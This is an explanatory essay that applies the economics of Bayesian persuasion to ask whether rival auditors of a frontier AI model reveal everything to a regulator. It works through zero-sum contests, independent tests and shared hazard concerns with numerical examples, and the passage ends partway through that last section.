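# Do competing auditors of a frontier AI model fully disclose to a regulator?

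## What is full disclosure, and what would one auditor do alone?

In an independent audit of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, an outside body tests the model and reports what it finds. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists uses of these audits, including verifying claims about AI systems and checking compliance with regulations. Suppose several auditors examine the same model, each deciding for itself what to test and what to reveal, and a single regulator reads all the reports and must then allow or restrict the model. The auditors may have their own reasons for wanting one decision or the other. Whether competition between them leaves the regulator fully informed is a question for the part of information economics called "competition in persuasion".

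In 2026 the auditors are mostly specialist research organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Some of them now work inside the developer. A team of six will do so for four months under the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

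### Beliefs, tests and full disclosure

Economists call the fact that the regulator wants to know the *state*. The running example has two possible states: the model is dangerous, or it is safe. Before any audit the regulator puts the probability of danger at 0.3, and the auditors agree with it. That number is the *prior*. A *test* is any procedure whose results depend on the state, however loosely. It could be a battery of hacking tasks or a month of attempts to break the model's safeguards. (The economic papers say "signal" or "experiment" for a test, "sender" for an auditor and "receiver" for the regulator.)

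When a result comes in, the regulator uses Bayes' rule to update its probability that the model is dangerous. It multiplies the prior by the chance that a dangerous model would produce this result, then divides by the overall chance of the result to get the new probability, called the *posterior*. Suppose the prior is 0.3, a dangerous model always fails a certain test, and a safe model fails it one time in ten. The overall chance of a failure is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37. A failure raises the probability of danger to 0.3/0.37, or about 0.81, and a pass lowers it to 0.

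The average of those two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is again 0.3. This average equals the prior for every test, so no auditor can design one that will, on average, make a rational regulator more or less worried. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the paper on which most of this literature builds, shows that this is the only limit, because every set of posteriors that averages to the prior can be produced by some test. An auditor choosing a test is therefore choosing a set of higher and lower posteriors that average to 0.3.

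*Full disclosure* means that the reports together always move the regulator's posterior to 0 or 1, leaving the regulator certain. Under partial disclosure, the reports change the regulator's belief but leave doubt that a further test could remove.

Economists compare tests that fall short of full disclosure using an order that the statistician David Blackwell developed in the early 1950s. One test is more informative than another if someone could reproduce the second by adding noise to the results of the first. The more informative test spreads the posteriors further apart around the same average. Blackwell proved that one test ranks above another exactly when every decision-maker, whatever its stakes, would do at least as well with it. Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked. For example, one test might never miss a dangerous model but raise some false alarms, while another catches only half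 of the dangerous models but never flags a safe one. Only the first can prove that a model is safe, and only the second can prove that a model is dangerous, so adding noise to either test cannot reproduce the other.

### What each auditor does alone

The regulator values a correct decision at 1 and a mistake at 0, so it restricts the model whenever its posterior is at least 0.5. At exactly 0.5 both decisions are equally good, and the example assumes the regulator restricts. With no audit, the probability stays at 0.3 and the regulator allows the model.

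We now add two auditors with exaggerated preferences. One always wants restriction, so it gets a payoff of 1 if the regulator restricts the model and 0 if not, whatever the truth. The other always wants deployment and has the opposite payoffs. We consider each auditor alone before considering them together.

The restriction-minded auditor is in the position of the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's opening example. The prosecutor wants a conviction, while the judge wants a just verdict and starts from a 0.3 probability of guilt. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Even though the judge knows all this, the prosecutor can get a conviction 60% of the time, rather than the 30% one might expect.

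In the audit version, suppose that 300 of a thousand models are dangerous and 700 are safe. The auditor who favors restriction designs a test that flags every dangerous model and 3/7 of the safe ones, which makes 300 true flags and 300 false ones. The regulator knows how the test was designed, so it concludes that a flagged model is dangerous with probability exactly 0.5, and it restricts the model. The auditor clears the other 400 models, all of which are safe. The regulator has restricted 600 models although it knows that only 300 are dangerous, and nobody has deceived it.

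An auditor might build such a test by setting a low threshold for a dangerous score. No other design would serve it better. If it flagged more safe models, the posterior after a flag would fall below 0.5 and the regulator would stop acting on flags. If it flagged fewer, it would get fewer restrictions than it could have had. Missing a dangerous model would only hurt the auditor, since true flags make the false ones credible. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove versions of both features for a much wider class of cases. When the receiver takes the action that the sender likes least, it is certain that the action is right. When it remains in doubt, it is indifferent between two actions, except in some special cases.

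An auditor who favors deployment runs no test, because the regulator already plans to allow the model. The regulator then allows all thousand models, including the 300 dangerous ones. Any test too weak to raise the posterior probability of danger to 0.5 would serve this auditor equally well, while a stronger test could only reduce the number of models allowed.

| Test | Models restricted | Safe models restricted | Dangerous models allowed | Correct decisions |
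|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (deployment-minded auditor) | 0 | 0 | 300 | 700 |
| Flags all dangerous and 3/7 of safe models (restriction-minded auditor) | 600 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Full disclosure | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

In the last column, the restriction-minded auditor provides information in Blackwell's sense, but the regulator gains nothing from it. The audit changes the kind of mistakes the regulator makes, but the total is 300 with or without it.

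A regulator might object that allowing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a safe one, and this view makes it easier to persuade to restrict. If the first mistake is one and a half times as bad as the second, the regulator restricts from a posterior of 0.4 upward. The restriction-minded auditor can then raise more false alarms per true one, and it obtains restriction for 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of models. If the threshold falls to 0.3, the regulator restricts everything by default, so the restriction-minded auditor has no reason to test and the deployment-minded one does. Under a more demanding standard of proof, with a threshold of 0.9, the restriction-minded auditor can secure restriction for only a third of models, nearly all of them dangerous.

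### Reading an auditor's incentives off a graph

The 3/7 came from trial and error. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a method that finds it directly and works for any payoffs. The theory of several auditors uses the same method.

The auditor's *value function*, v(p), is the payoff the auditor can expect when the regulator acts on a posterior probability of danger p. For the restriction-minded auditor, the graph of v(p) against p is a single step, with a value of 0 for every p below 0.5 and 1 for every p from 0.5 up.

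If the auditor runs no test, the regulator stays at p = 0.3 and the auditor gets v(0.3) = 0. A test with two results replaces that point on the graph with two, one on each side of 0.3. Because the posteriors average to the prior, the auditor's expected payoff is the height at p = 0.3 of the straight line joining the two points. Under full disclosure, the line runs from p = 0, where the payoff is 0, to p = 1, where it is 1, so its height at p = 0.3 is 0.3. Under the auditor's preferred test, the line runs from p = 0 to p = 0.5, where the payoff jumps to 1, so its height at p = 0.3 is 0.6. No line between two points of the graph is higher at p = 0.3.

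Doing the same for every possible prior traces out a second curve, V(p), the highest payoff that any test can secure from each starting belief. For the restriction-minded auditor

V(p) = 2p for p up to 0.5, and V(p) = 1 for p above 0.5.

This is the smallest concave function that never falls below the value function v. (A function is concave if a straight line between two points on its graph never rises above the graph.) Drawing it is like stretching a string over the top of v's graph. Economists call the procedure *concavification*. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler had used it earlier, in work on repeated games.

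An auditor gains from testing if V lies above v at the prior, and gains nothing if the two curves touch there. The same comparison works at any belief the regulator might reach later. Suppose earlier reports have moved the regulator to p = 0.2. The restriction-minded auditor has v(0.2) = 0 and V(0.2) = 0.4, so it would like to reveal more. At p = 0.6 both curves equal 1, and it would like everyone to stop. For this auditor the curves touch at p = 0 and at every p from 0.5 upward.

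The deployment-minded auditor's graph is the mirror image, with v equal to 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is 0.5 or higher. The string is flat at 1 up to p = 0.5, then falls along 2(1 − p) to 0 at p = 1. It touches v everywhere below 0.5, so this auditor runs no test at a prior of 0.3, and it touches v again at p = 1. From 0.5 up to but not including 1, the string lies above v, so the auditor would gain by revealing more. At a prior of 0.7, this auditor would be the one to run a test, which would clear every safe model and just under 3/7 of the dangerous ones.

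Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains from persuasion when there is news it would want to share and the receiver, at the prior, strictly prefers its default action. The second condition lets the sender balance favorable news with unfavorable news that doesn't change the receiver's action. In the example, when the restriction-minded auditor clears a model, the regulator's belief drops from 0.3 to 0, but the regulator would have allowed that model anyway.

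Full disclosure is the auditor's best choice if v is convex, meaning that it bends upward, and no disclosure is best if v is concave. An auditor that cared only about correct decisions would have the regulator's own value function, which equals 1 − p up to 0.5 and p after that. This function is V-shaped and therefore convex, and the string stretched over it lies flat at 1, so the auditor would tell the regulator everything even without a rival. An auditor whose next contract depends on the regulator remaining unsure has a payoff that peaks somewhere in the middle of the graph and falls on both sides. If that curve is concave throughout, the auditor will disclose nothing at any prior.

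### Two ways of holding back

In the example, neither auditor hides anything. The restriction-minded auditor publishes every flag and clearance, along with a false-alarm rate of 3/7. The deployment-minded auditor has no results to hide because it never produced any. Each limits what the regulator learns by not running a more revealing test. An auditor conceals a result when it runs the revealing test, learns something unwelcome and leaves it out of the report.

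The difference matters for policy because a law that forced both auditors to publish everything they found would not change any number in the table above. Both kinds of gap occur in practice, although the developer often creates them. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that the auditor requests, which determines what Transluce can test. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the tests and the evidence existed, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

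Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot conceal a result from the receiver. They defend this assumption with cases where outside rules enforce it. American constitutional law requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and leading medical journals consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling any subjects. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that outcomes stay the same under a weaker assumption, where the sender can withhold a result but not falsify it, and the receiver knows which test the sender ran. The sender does at least as well in their model as under any other form of communication, so 60% is the most the restriction-minded auditor could achieve by informing the regulator in any way.

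### The baseline assumptions

With one auditor, the prediction is simply its best test, given how the regulator will respond. With several, each auditor's best test depends on what the others do, and the theory looks for an *equilibrium*: a set of choices from which no auditor gains by changing its own choice alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, extend the single-sender analysis in this way. Their companion paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, restricts the tests that each sender can run. The simplest version of the theory rests on these assumptions:

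- Tests are free, and every auditor can run any test whatever. That includes tests whose errors coincide with a rival's, so that an auditor can repeat a rival's test exactly, or refine it. The assumption fails if one auditor has better access to the model than another, or if each auditor's measurements carry their own random noise.
- The regulator sees the design of every test, including how often it raises false alarms.
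- Results are public and true.
- No auditor starts out knowing more about the model than the regulator does. Otherwise the choice of test would itself be a clue, and the regulator would have to interpret it.
- The auditors choose their tests simultaneously. If they moved in turn, one might keep quiet about something it would like to reveal, for fear of provoking the others into revealing more.
- The regulator is a perfect Bayesian who can process any quantity of reports at no cost. An auditor therefore cannot bury a rival's finding under a heap of useless ones. It can add to what the regulator learns from others and can never subtract from it.

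Other simplifications matter less. Gentzkow and Kamenica show that the analysis also holds for several regulators who all see the same results, and for a regulator with some private information. They also say that their main results require auditors to have a free and unlimited choice of tests and no private information, and the regulator to be perfectly rational.

"Any test whatever" sounds absurd for AI models, since no existing test can establish for certain that a model is safe. Kamenica and Gentzkow address this by redefining the state as the result of the most informative test that anyone could run, instead of the underlying truth about the model. An auditor then chooses how much of that result to blur, and the mathematics stays the same. But full disclosure then means only that the regulator knows everything the best available tests could tell it about the model. If those tests cannot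 detect some danger, the regulator will not know of it either.

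## Why does a zero-sum contest force auditors to disclose?

In the running example, the restriction-minded auditor working alone can get the regulator to restrict 600 of 1,000 models, and the deployment-minded auditor working alone can keep all 1,000 in use. If both audit for the same regulator, together they reveal which models are dangerous, and the regulator restricts those 300 and allows the other 700.

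The two auditors' interests are zero-sum because whatever one gains from a decision, the other loses. Their payoffs sum to 1 rather than 0, but adding a constant to an auditor's payoff doesn't change its choices. This section explains why zero-sum interests lead to full disclosure and how far the result generalizes.

### An equilibrium, or the only equilibrium?

Full disclosure is an equilibrium whenever there are at least two auditors, whether or not they are rivals. If every auditor runs a test that fully reveals the state, no auditor can change what the regulator learns by switching to a different test, because the other auditors' tests still reveal the state. No auditor therefore gains by switching.

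Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that full disclosure is an equilibrium even if all the auditors have identical preferences and would rather the regulator learned nothing. They call this "a seemingly unappealing prediction". Two auditors who both want deployment would disclose everything, each only because the other does. They seem unlikely to settle on this equilibrium, because of any two equilibria that Blackwell's order can rank, every auditor likes the less informative one at least as well.

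So the existence of a fully revealing equilibrium gives a regulator little assurance, because there may be other equilibria in which auditors disclose less. In a zero-sum contest, full disclosure is typically the only equilibrium. For example, when Gentzkow and Kamenica add a defense attorney, who always wants an acquittal, to the example of the prosecutor and the judge, every equilibrium is fully revealing.

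### How each auditor undercuts the other

If the restriction-minded auditor were alone, it would choose a test that flags all 300 dangerous models and 300 of the safe ones. A flagged model would then have a 50% chance of being dangerous, just enough for the regulator to restrict it. If it used this test in a contest, the deployment-minded auditor would have a reason to run its own test, one that identifies 3 of the 300 dangerous models with certainty and flags no others. Of the other 597 models flagged by the first test, 297, or 49.7%, are dangerous, so the regulator would allow them all and restrict only the 3.

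The restriction-minded auditor can respond by flagging 3 fewer safe models. The doubtful group shrinks to 594, exactly half of them dangerous, and the regulator restricts the whole group again. The deployment-minded auditor then exposes another 3 dangerous models. Each round removes 6 models from the doubtful group, 3 known to be dangerous and 3 known to be safe, so the group is empty after 100 rounds.

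In the theory, the auditors choose their tests once and at the same time, so this exchange never takes place. But it shows why no point along the way is an equilibrium, since at every point at least one auditor would rather have chosen a slightly more revealing test.

Both auditors end up worse off than they would be alone, but they can't strike a deal to reveal less. Their payoffs always sum to the same amount, so any deal that is better for one is worse for the other.

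### A proof in which auditors can copy each other's tests

Gentzkow and Kamenica's general proof assumes that tests can be correlated, so that an auditor can repeat a rival's test, errors included, and then test further after whichever results it chooses. For example, it could run another test on only the models that the rival flagged. Such an auditor can bring about any outcome more informative than its rivals' reports, but not a less informative one.

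At any posterior the regulator might hold in equilibrium, no auditor can gain from further testing, or it would have tested further. In the graphs from the previous section, this means that each auditor's value function v must touch the string V stretched over it at that belief. In the running example, the restriction-minded auditor's two curves touch at 0 and everywhere from 0.5 up, while the deployment-minded auditor's touch everywhere below 0.5 and at 1. The only beliefs at which both pairs touch are 0 and 1, so the regulator always ends up certain.

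The regulator's standard of proof no longer affects the result. With a single auditor, moving the threshold changed how many models the regulator restricted, and lowering it to 0.3 even changed which auditor had a reason to test. With two opposed auditors, moving the threshold only moves the border between the two ranges, which still have only 0 and 1 in common. The prior doesn't affect the result either, unless it is already 0 or 1.

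For other zero-sum payoffs, the proof needs two more steps. The auditors' payoffs sum to a constant at every belief, so any changes in their expected payoffs from a further test must sum to zero. In equilibrium no auditor gains from further testing, so none of the changes can be positive, and they must therefore all be zero. Every auditor is thus indifferent to every further test, at every posterior the regulator might hold.

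The last step is to show that auditors can't be that indifferent while the regulator is still in doubt. At a posterior of 0.4 in the running example, the restriction-minded auditor would gain from a fully revealing test, which would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 0.4 and cut its rival's from 1 to 0.6. At 0.6, the rival would gain, because the same test would raise its expected payoff from 0 to 0.4 and cut the restriction-minded auditor's from 1 to 0.6.

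The same is true of any value function that isn't a straight line. If the graph bends or jumps, then at some belief m a test would change the auditor's expected payoff. From any other uncertain belief, a first test can take the regulator to m some of the time. Either the first test alone changes the auditor's expected payoff, or adding the second test at m does. The auditor is therefore never indifferent to further testing at an uncertain belief, so the regulator can't hold one in equilibrium.

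With three states, the argument first rules out posteriors that give positive probability to all three states, then those that give positive probability to only two. The same method works for any number of states.

Copying a rival's test, including its errors, is difficult for an auditor. The auditor must also know which test the rival will run, so Gentzkow and Kamenica consider only equilibria in which no auditor chooses its test at random.

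### A proof with independent tests

Two audit teams that write their own tasks and employ their own staff will make separate mistakes. Ravindran and Cui (2022), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, prove a similar result for tests that are independent given the state. Independence here means that among dangerous models, and among safe ones, one auditor's result doesn't help predict the other's. Their example is lobbyists who commission separate scientific reports to sway a politician.

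An auditor has less control here because it can't tailor a further test to each of its rival's results. Every result it produces has to be effective whatever the rival's test finds. But it can produce results so strong that the rival's vague ones can't outweigh them.

To see how, we need the rule for combining two independent results. Suppose one of them would, by itself, move the regulator from the prior π to a belief x, and the other would move it to y. The regulator who sees both ends up at

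β(x, y) = (1 − π)xy / (xy − πx − πy + π).

The rule is simpler when stated in odds. The odds of danger given both results are the odds given the first alone, times the odds given the second alone, divided by the prior odds. If either result is conclusive, the other does not change the odds.

Suppose the deployment-minded auditor runs a vague test that, on its own, would leave the regulator's probability that the model is dangerous at either 0.1 or 0.5, equally often. Out of a thousand models, 250 dangerous and 250 safe ones get the higher result, and 50 dangerous and 450 safe ones get the lower. The restriction-minded auditor then runs a test that flags every dangerous model and one in nine of the safe ones. On its own, a flag would raise the regulator's probability to about 0.79, or odds of 27 to 7.

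If a flagged model gets the lower result from the rival's test, the odds are (27/7) × (1/9) ÷ (3/7) = 1, so the posterior is exactly 0.5 and the regulator restricts. If the model gets the higher result, the posterior is 0.9.

| Restriction-minded auditor's test | Deployment-minded auditor's test | Dangerous models | Safe models | Posterior | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Higher result | 250 | 27.8 | 0.9 | Restrict |
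| Flag | Lower result | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | Restrict |
| No flag | Either result | 0 | 622.2 | 0 | Allow |

The regulator restricts every flagged model, or 37.8% of the total, against 30% under full disclosure.

That difference rules out the vague test. Either auditor could reveal the state alone, so the restriction-minded auditor can always get 30% of models restricted and the deployment-minded auditor can always get 70% approved. These shares add up to 100%, so if one auditor got more than its share, the other would get less than it could secure alone. In equilibrium, each auditor therefore gets exactly what it would get under full disclosure. Under the vague test, the regulator approves only 62.2% of models, so the deployment-minded auditor would do better to reveal everything.

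The restriction-minded auditor has a better reply to this test than the flag. If it ran no test, the regulator would restrict half the models, but only because the rival's higher result reaches the threshold. If that result led to 0.49 instead, running no test would produce no restrictions, while the same flag would still get 37.8% of models restricted.

To design the flag, an auditor needs to know only the lowest belief short of certainty that its rival's test can produce. If that belief is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the auditor flags one safe model in 99 instead of one in nine, and the regulator restricts 30.7% of models. The margin over 30% shrinks as the rival's test reveals more, but it disappears only when that test leaves no doubt.

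Likewise, if its rival's test leaves any doubt, the deployment-minded auditor can design results that keep the regulator's belief below 0.5 wherever doubt remains. The test that exposed three dangerous models in the earlier example did this. Each auditor must therefore reveal everything by itself, and the regulator gets the complete answer twice. The theory assumes that tests are free, so this duplication adds no expense.

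Ravindran and Cui's general proof for two states works the same way. They say that an auditor has an advantage at a given belief if its payoff there is higher than what it would expect if somebody then revealed the state. In the running example, the restriction-minded auditor has an advantage from 0.5 up to (but not including) 1, and its rival has one between 0 and 0.5. In a zero-sum contest, one auditor's advantage is always somebody else's disadvantage. Unless payoffs are linear, some auditor has an advantage in the range closest to a belief of 0 or 1. If the regulator is still unsure, a strong enough result will move its belief into that range, or past it to where nobody has an advantage. Any vagueness from its rival then gives that auditor more than its full-disclosure payoff, which can't happen in equilibrium.

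### Which assumptions the second proof relaxes

Ravindran and Cui show that a zero-sum contest forces full disclosure even when auditors' tests are independent. Independence takes away some of the replies that an auditor could make to a vague rival, but the remaining replies are enough. They also show that the result still holds if auditors can run correlated tests as well, so it includes Gentzkow and Kamenica's zero-sum result, apart from a technical condition that rules out payoffs that oscillate infinitely often. A regulator therefore doesn't need to know whether its auditors' errors are related.

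Choosing at random among finitely many tests is no longer a problem, because it amounts to running one more independent test. If tests can have infinitely many possible results, there may be no lowest belief for the rival to aim at, and the proof needs an extra condition on the slope of the payoffs near 0 or 1. Payoffs like those in the running example satisfy this condition.

Gentzkow and Kamenica's result requires auditors who start out knowing no more than the regulator. Ravindran and Cui let each auditor begin with some private evidence, as a defense attorney might, so long as it doesn't rule out any state. Under the same slope condition, every equilibrium is still fully revealing. The regulator may infer something from an auditor's choice of test, but that inference is limited, and a strong enough test result outweighs it.

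Both proofs require a wide choice of tests. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* (2024), a paper on computing equilibria of such games, notes that Ravindran and Cui's result depends on senders having tests with at least as many possible results as there are states. The more serious requirement is that every auditor can reveal the state. When auditors have limited means, the result can fail even if they are completely opposed. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), for example, each sender has a limited reporting budget, and silence on both sides can be an equilibrium.

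### Payoffs that are straight lines

A zero-sum contest can reveal nothing. Suppose the regulator sets an insurance charge proportional to its probability that the model is dangerous, instead of choosing whether to restrict or allow the model. One auditor wants the charge to be high and the other wants it to be low, so their interests are completely opposed. But the regulator's average posterior is 0.3 whatever tests they run, so the average charge is always the same. Neither auditor can gain or lose by testing, so any combination of tests is an equilibrium, including no tests.

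Ravindran and Cui prove that with two states, every equilibrium is fully revealing if and only if the auditors' payoffs are nonlinear, meaning that some auditor cares which tests get run. With more states, the same condition must hold for every pair. That is, once the regulator has narrowed the possibilities down to any two states, some auditor's payoff must be nonlinear in the regulator's belief about which of the two is true. If every auditor's payoff is linear for some pair, the regulator may be unable to tell those two states apart.

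Payoffs are rarely exactly linear when a regulator must choose from a short list of decisions, because they jump at the belief where the regulator switches decisions. Linear payoffs are easier to imagine when the regulator adjusts something continuously, like the charge.

### Contests that are only partly zero-sum

Both papers show that full disclosure is still the only equilibrium when only some of the auditors are in the contest, provided that those auditors' payoffs sum to zero and meet the nonlinearity condition. The other auditors can have any preferences. An auditor who would prefer to keep the regulator ignorant can't do so if two others on the panel are opposed to each other, because it can't remove the information they supply.

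Auditors' interests may never be exactly zero-sum, so it matters whether the result survives small departures from that case. Ravindran and Cui's Proposition 4 addresses this. As the auditors' payoffs approach those of a zero-sum contest that meets the nonlinearity condition, the information they reveal in equilibrium converges to full disclosure, provided it converges at all.

Auditors with nearly opposed interests have little to gain jointly from keeping the regulator in doubt. In equilibrium, no auditor can exceed its full-disclosure payoff by more than that joint gain. But if a rival's test is vague, an auditor can exploit it to exceed that payoff by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero as the joint gain does. Once the joint gain is smaller than this amount, the vague test can't be part of an equilibrium.

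This result is reassuring, but it describes a limit, so a regulator can't use it to work out how much doubt to expect from auditors whose interests overlap by, say, a tenth. In some cases a small overlap makes no difference. For example, when Gentzkow and Kamenica give their two attorneys a shared cost of disclosure, full disclosure remains the only equilibrium as long as the cost is low enough.

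Shared interests between auditors can also help the regulator. Ravindran and Cui describe a trial in which the jury convicts if its probability of guilt is at least 0.9, acquits if it is at most 0.3, and otherwise reaches no verdict, resulting in a mistrial. Each attorney gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Their payoffs from a mistrial sum to less than zero, perhaps because both would have to prepare for a second trial. If a mistrial were possible in equilibrium, their expected payoffs would also sum to less than zero, so at least one attorney would do better by revealing everything. Mistrials therefore never happen in equilibrium. The jury always ends up with a belief at which the contest is zero-sum, so the earlier argument applies. The same would be true for a regulator that can postpone its decision, if the two auditors' payoffs from delay summed to less than zero.

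### Learning what matters for the decision

A zero-sum contest guarantees that the regulator learns enough to decide correctly. If there are only two states, the regulator must then learn which one is true, because it wants to restrict in one and allow in the other. With more states, it can learn enough to decide correctly without learning the exact state.

In Ravindran and Cui's example, a politician is unsure whether the threat from climate change is low, medium or high, and can pass no law, a weak law or a strong law. An oil lobbyist gets 1 from no law, 0.5 from a weak law and 0 from a strong law. An environmental lobbyist gets 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The politician wants no law if the threat is low and a strong law if it is high. If the threat is medium, the politician gets 0 from no law, 0.5 from a weak law and ρ from a strong law, where ρ is between 0 and 1.

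If ρ is below 0.5, the politician wants a different law in each state, and the lobbyists reveal the state in every equilibrium. If ρ is above 0.5, the politician wants the strong law for both medium and high threats. The lobbyists still reveal whether the threat is low, because the law depends on it. But once the politician knows that the threat is at least medium, the strong law will pass either way, so neither lobbyist has a reason to reveal whether the threat is medium or high. They might do so anyway, but in some equilibria they don't.

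More generally, when a single decision-maker chooses from a finite list, and nobody is exactly indifferent between two decisions in any state, the decision-maker always makes the decision it would make if it knew the state. It learns the state itself in every equilibrium only if it would make a different decision in each state.

Suppose that a model can be safe, moderately dangerous or severely dangerous, and that the regulator would restrict it in either of the last two cases. Opposed auditors will establish whether the model is dangerous, but they may leave open how dangerous it is. The missing detail wouldn't change the regulator's decision, but it might matter a good deal to other readers of the reports, such as an engineer trying to fix the model or a legislature considering whether the rules are strict enough.

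The result also changes if the regulator is a committee. Ravindran and Cui give an example of an election with three voters, two equally likely states and two politicians, each of whom only wants to win. One voter always prefers the first politician, another does only in state 1, and the last does only in state 2. The latter two voters care more about the state in which they prefer the second politician, so if they don't know the state, both vote for the second politician, who wins. If they do know it, one of them votes for the first politician instead, and the first politician wins in either state.

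The first politician therefore has a strong incentive to reveal the state, and in every equilibrium the voters learn it. The rule for a single decision-maker would suggest less disclosure, because the winner would be the same in both states. Learning the state also leaves two of the three voters worse off, on average, than learning nothing. In this theory, more information can't harm a single regulator, but it can harm most members of a board that decides by majority vote.

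### Why two decisions are a special case

If the regulator has only two possible decisions and auditors care only about which one it makes, full disclosure doesn't require one auditor's gain to equal another's loss. That requirement has made the zero-sum assumption look demanding so far, because real auditors differ in how much they care and there is no obvious reason why their gains and losses should match.

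Suppose one auditor gets 5 if the regulator restricts the model and 2 if the regulator allows it, while another gets 100 if the model is restricted and 101 if it is allowed. The payoffs sum to 105 if the model is restricted and 103 if it is allowed, so the contest isn't zero-sum as it stands. But subtracting 2 from the first auditor's payoffs and dividing by 3 gives 1 and 0, and subtracting 100 from the second auditor's gives 0 and 1, which are the payoffs in the running example.

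The rescaling doesn't change either auditor's behavior, because the first still wants to make restriction as likely as possible and the second still wants to make it as unlikely as possible. An auditor with a large contract at stake and one with a faint preference the other way are, for this purpose, as opposed as two who care equally.

Ravindran and Cui note that it is therefore enough for two auditors to prefer different decisions. Combined with the result about subsets, this means that a panel of nine deployment-minded auditors and one restriction-minded auditor reveals everything in every equilibrium. A regulator can get full disclosure from an unbalanced panel as long as it includes one dissenter who can run any test that the others can.

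The rescaling fails when auditors care about something besides the decision, such as hazardous details that a thorough report would make public. It can also fail when there is a third decision. Suppose the regulator can allow a model on condition that it undergoes further audits, and both auditors like this option best because it brings them more work. They still disagree about whether outright restriction is better than outright approval, but both gain if the regulator switches from either one to the conditional option, so no rescaling can make their payoffs sum to a constant.

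## When do shared interests let auditors hold back?

If two rival auditors share enough interests, such as keeping hazardous details from criminals, competition no longer forces them to disclose everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica give a method for working out what the regulator may then remain unsure about. The method works for any number of auditors with any payoffs.

### Which posteriors can survive

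The zero-sum proof used half of this method: in equilibrium, each auditor's value function v touches the string V at every posterior the regulator might hold. We call a posterior *acceptable* to an auditor if the two curves touch there. Gentzkow and Kamenica also prove the converse, that with two or more auditors, any set of posteriors that averages to the prior is an equilibrium outcome if every posterior in it is acceptable to every auditor.

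To see why, suppose that all the auditors run the same test and make the same errors, and that the test produces those posteriors. No auditor then has a reason to change what it does. Dropping out has no effect, because the other reports contain the same information. Testing further can only add information, and an auditor doesn't gain from adding any at an acceptable posterior.

This makes equilibria easy to find. We take the auditors one at a time, mark each one's acceptable posteriors on a line from 0 to 1, and keep the posteriors that every auditor accepts. We don't need to work out how the auditors would respond to each other. The endpoints 0 and 1, which make up full disclosure, are always among the posteriors we keep. Whether there are other equilibria depends on which other posteriors all the auditors accept.

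### Auditors who want the same thing

If both auditors are restriction-minded, each accepts a belief of 0 and any belief of 0.5 or higher, so the common list is the same as each auditor's own. The test that either would choose alone is therefore still an equilibrium with two auditors, and it leads the regulator to restrict 600 of 1,000 models. If both are deployment-minded, both accept the prior of 0.3, and the regulator may learn nothing from them.

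The same is true of any group of auditors with identical interests. A lone auditor's best test leads only to posteriors that it accepts, and auditors who share its interests accept them too. Hiring more such auditors therefore doesn't guarantee the regulator any more information than the first would have provided.

Auditors with shared interests may still disclose more than any of them would like. Posteriors of 0 and 0.8 also form an equilibrium for two restriction-minded auditors. The regulator then restricts 375 models, of which 300 are dangerous. Both auditors would prefer 600 restrictions, but neither can bring that about alone, because it can't take back what the other has revealed.

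### Rivals who share a cost

Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate partly shared interests with another trial, in which a prosecutor and a defense attorney disagree about the verdict. The defendant is a confessed terrorist, and the only doubt is whether the CIA got the confession legally or through torture. But whatever the trial reveals about the CIA's methods also helps terrorist organizations decide how much of their training to spend on resisting torture, and both attorneys would like those organizations to remain uncertain.

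This example from Gentzkow and Kamenica carries over to audits without much change, though they don't apply it there themselves. The two auditors are opposed, as in the running example, and winning the decision is worth 1 to each. Malicious outsiders also read the reports and choose an effort level, from 0 to 1, for exploiting this model or a similar one. The right level is 1 if the model has the dangerous capability and 0 if it doesn't, and the outsiders lose the square of the distance between their choice and the right level. They do best by setting their effort equal to the posterior p, which leaves them with an expected loss of p(1 − p). This loss is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5, and it is zero when the reports establish whether the model has the capability. Each auditor's payoff includes c times the outsiders' loss, so c measures how much the auditors care about keeping outsiders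 uninformed.

Evaluators do worry about this sort of harm. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, advises them to decide deliberately what to withhold, including datasets with safety-critical information. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would limit public reports to information that poses minimal hazards.

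The acceptable posteriors depend on how much each auditor loses from a further test. On average, a test lowers p(1 − p) by the variance of the posteriors it produces, so each auditor loses c times that variance.

Take the restriction-minded auditor at a posterior that is d below the regulator's threshold of 0.5. It could run a test that sometimes raises the posterior by d, to the threshold, and otherwise lowers it by some amount e. Because the posteriors must average to the starting belief, the test succeeds with probability e/(d + e), and that is also the auditor's expected gain. The variance is de, so the cost is cde. The gain exceeds the cost if

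d(d + e) < 1/c.

This condition is easiest to satisfy when e is tiny, meaning that the test is unlikely to succeed and barely changes the regulator's belief if it fails. The auditor therefore has a worthwhile test whenever d is less than 1/√c. It accepts posteriors up to 1/2 − 1/√c, which are too far from the threshold for a test to be worthwhile. It also accepts posteriors of 1/2 or more, where it already has the outcome it wants and more testing would only help the outsiders.

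The deployment-minded auditor is the mirror image. It accepts everything below 0.5 and everything from 1/2 + 1/√c up. The posteriors acceptable to both are therefore

p ≤ 1/2 − 1/√c, and p ≥ 1/2 + 1/√c.

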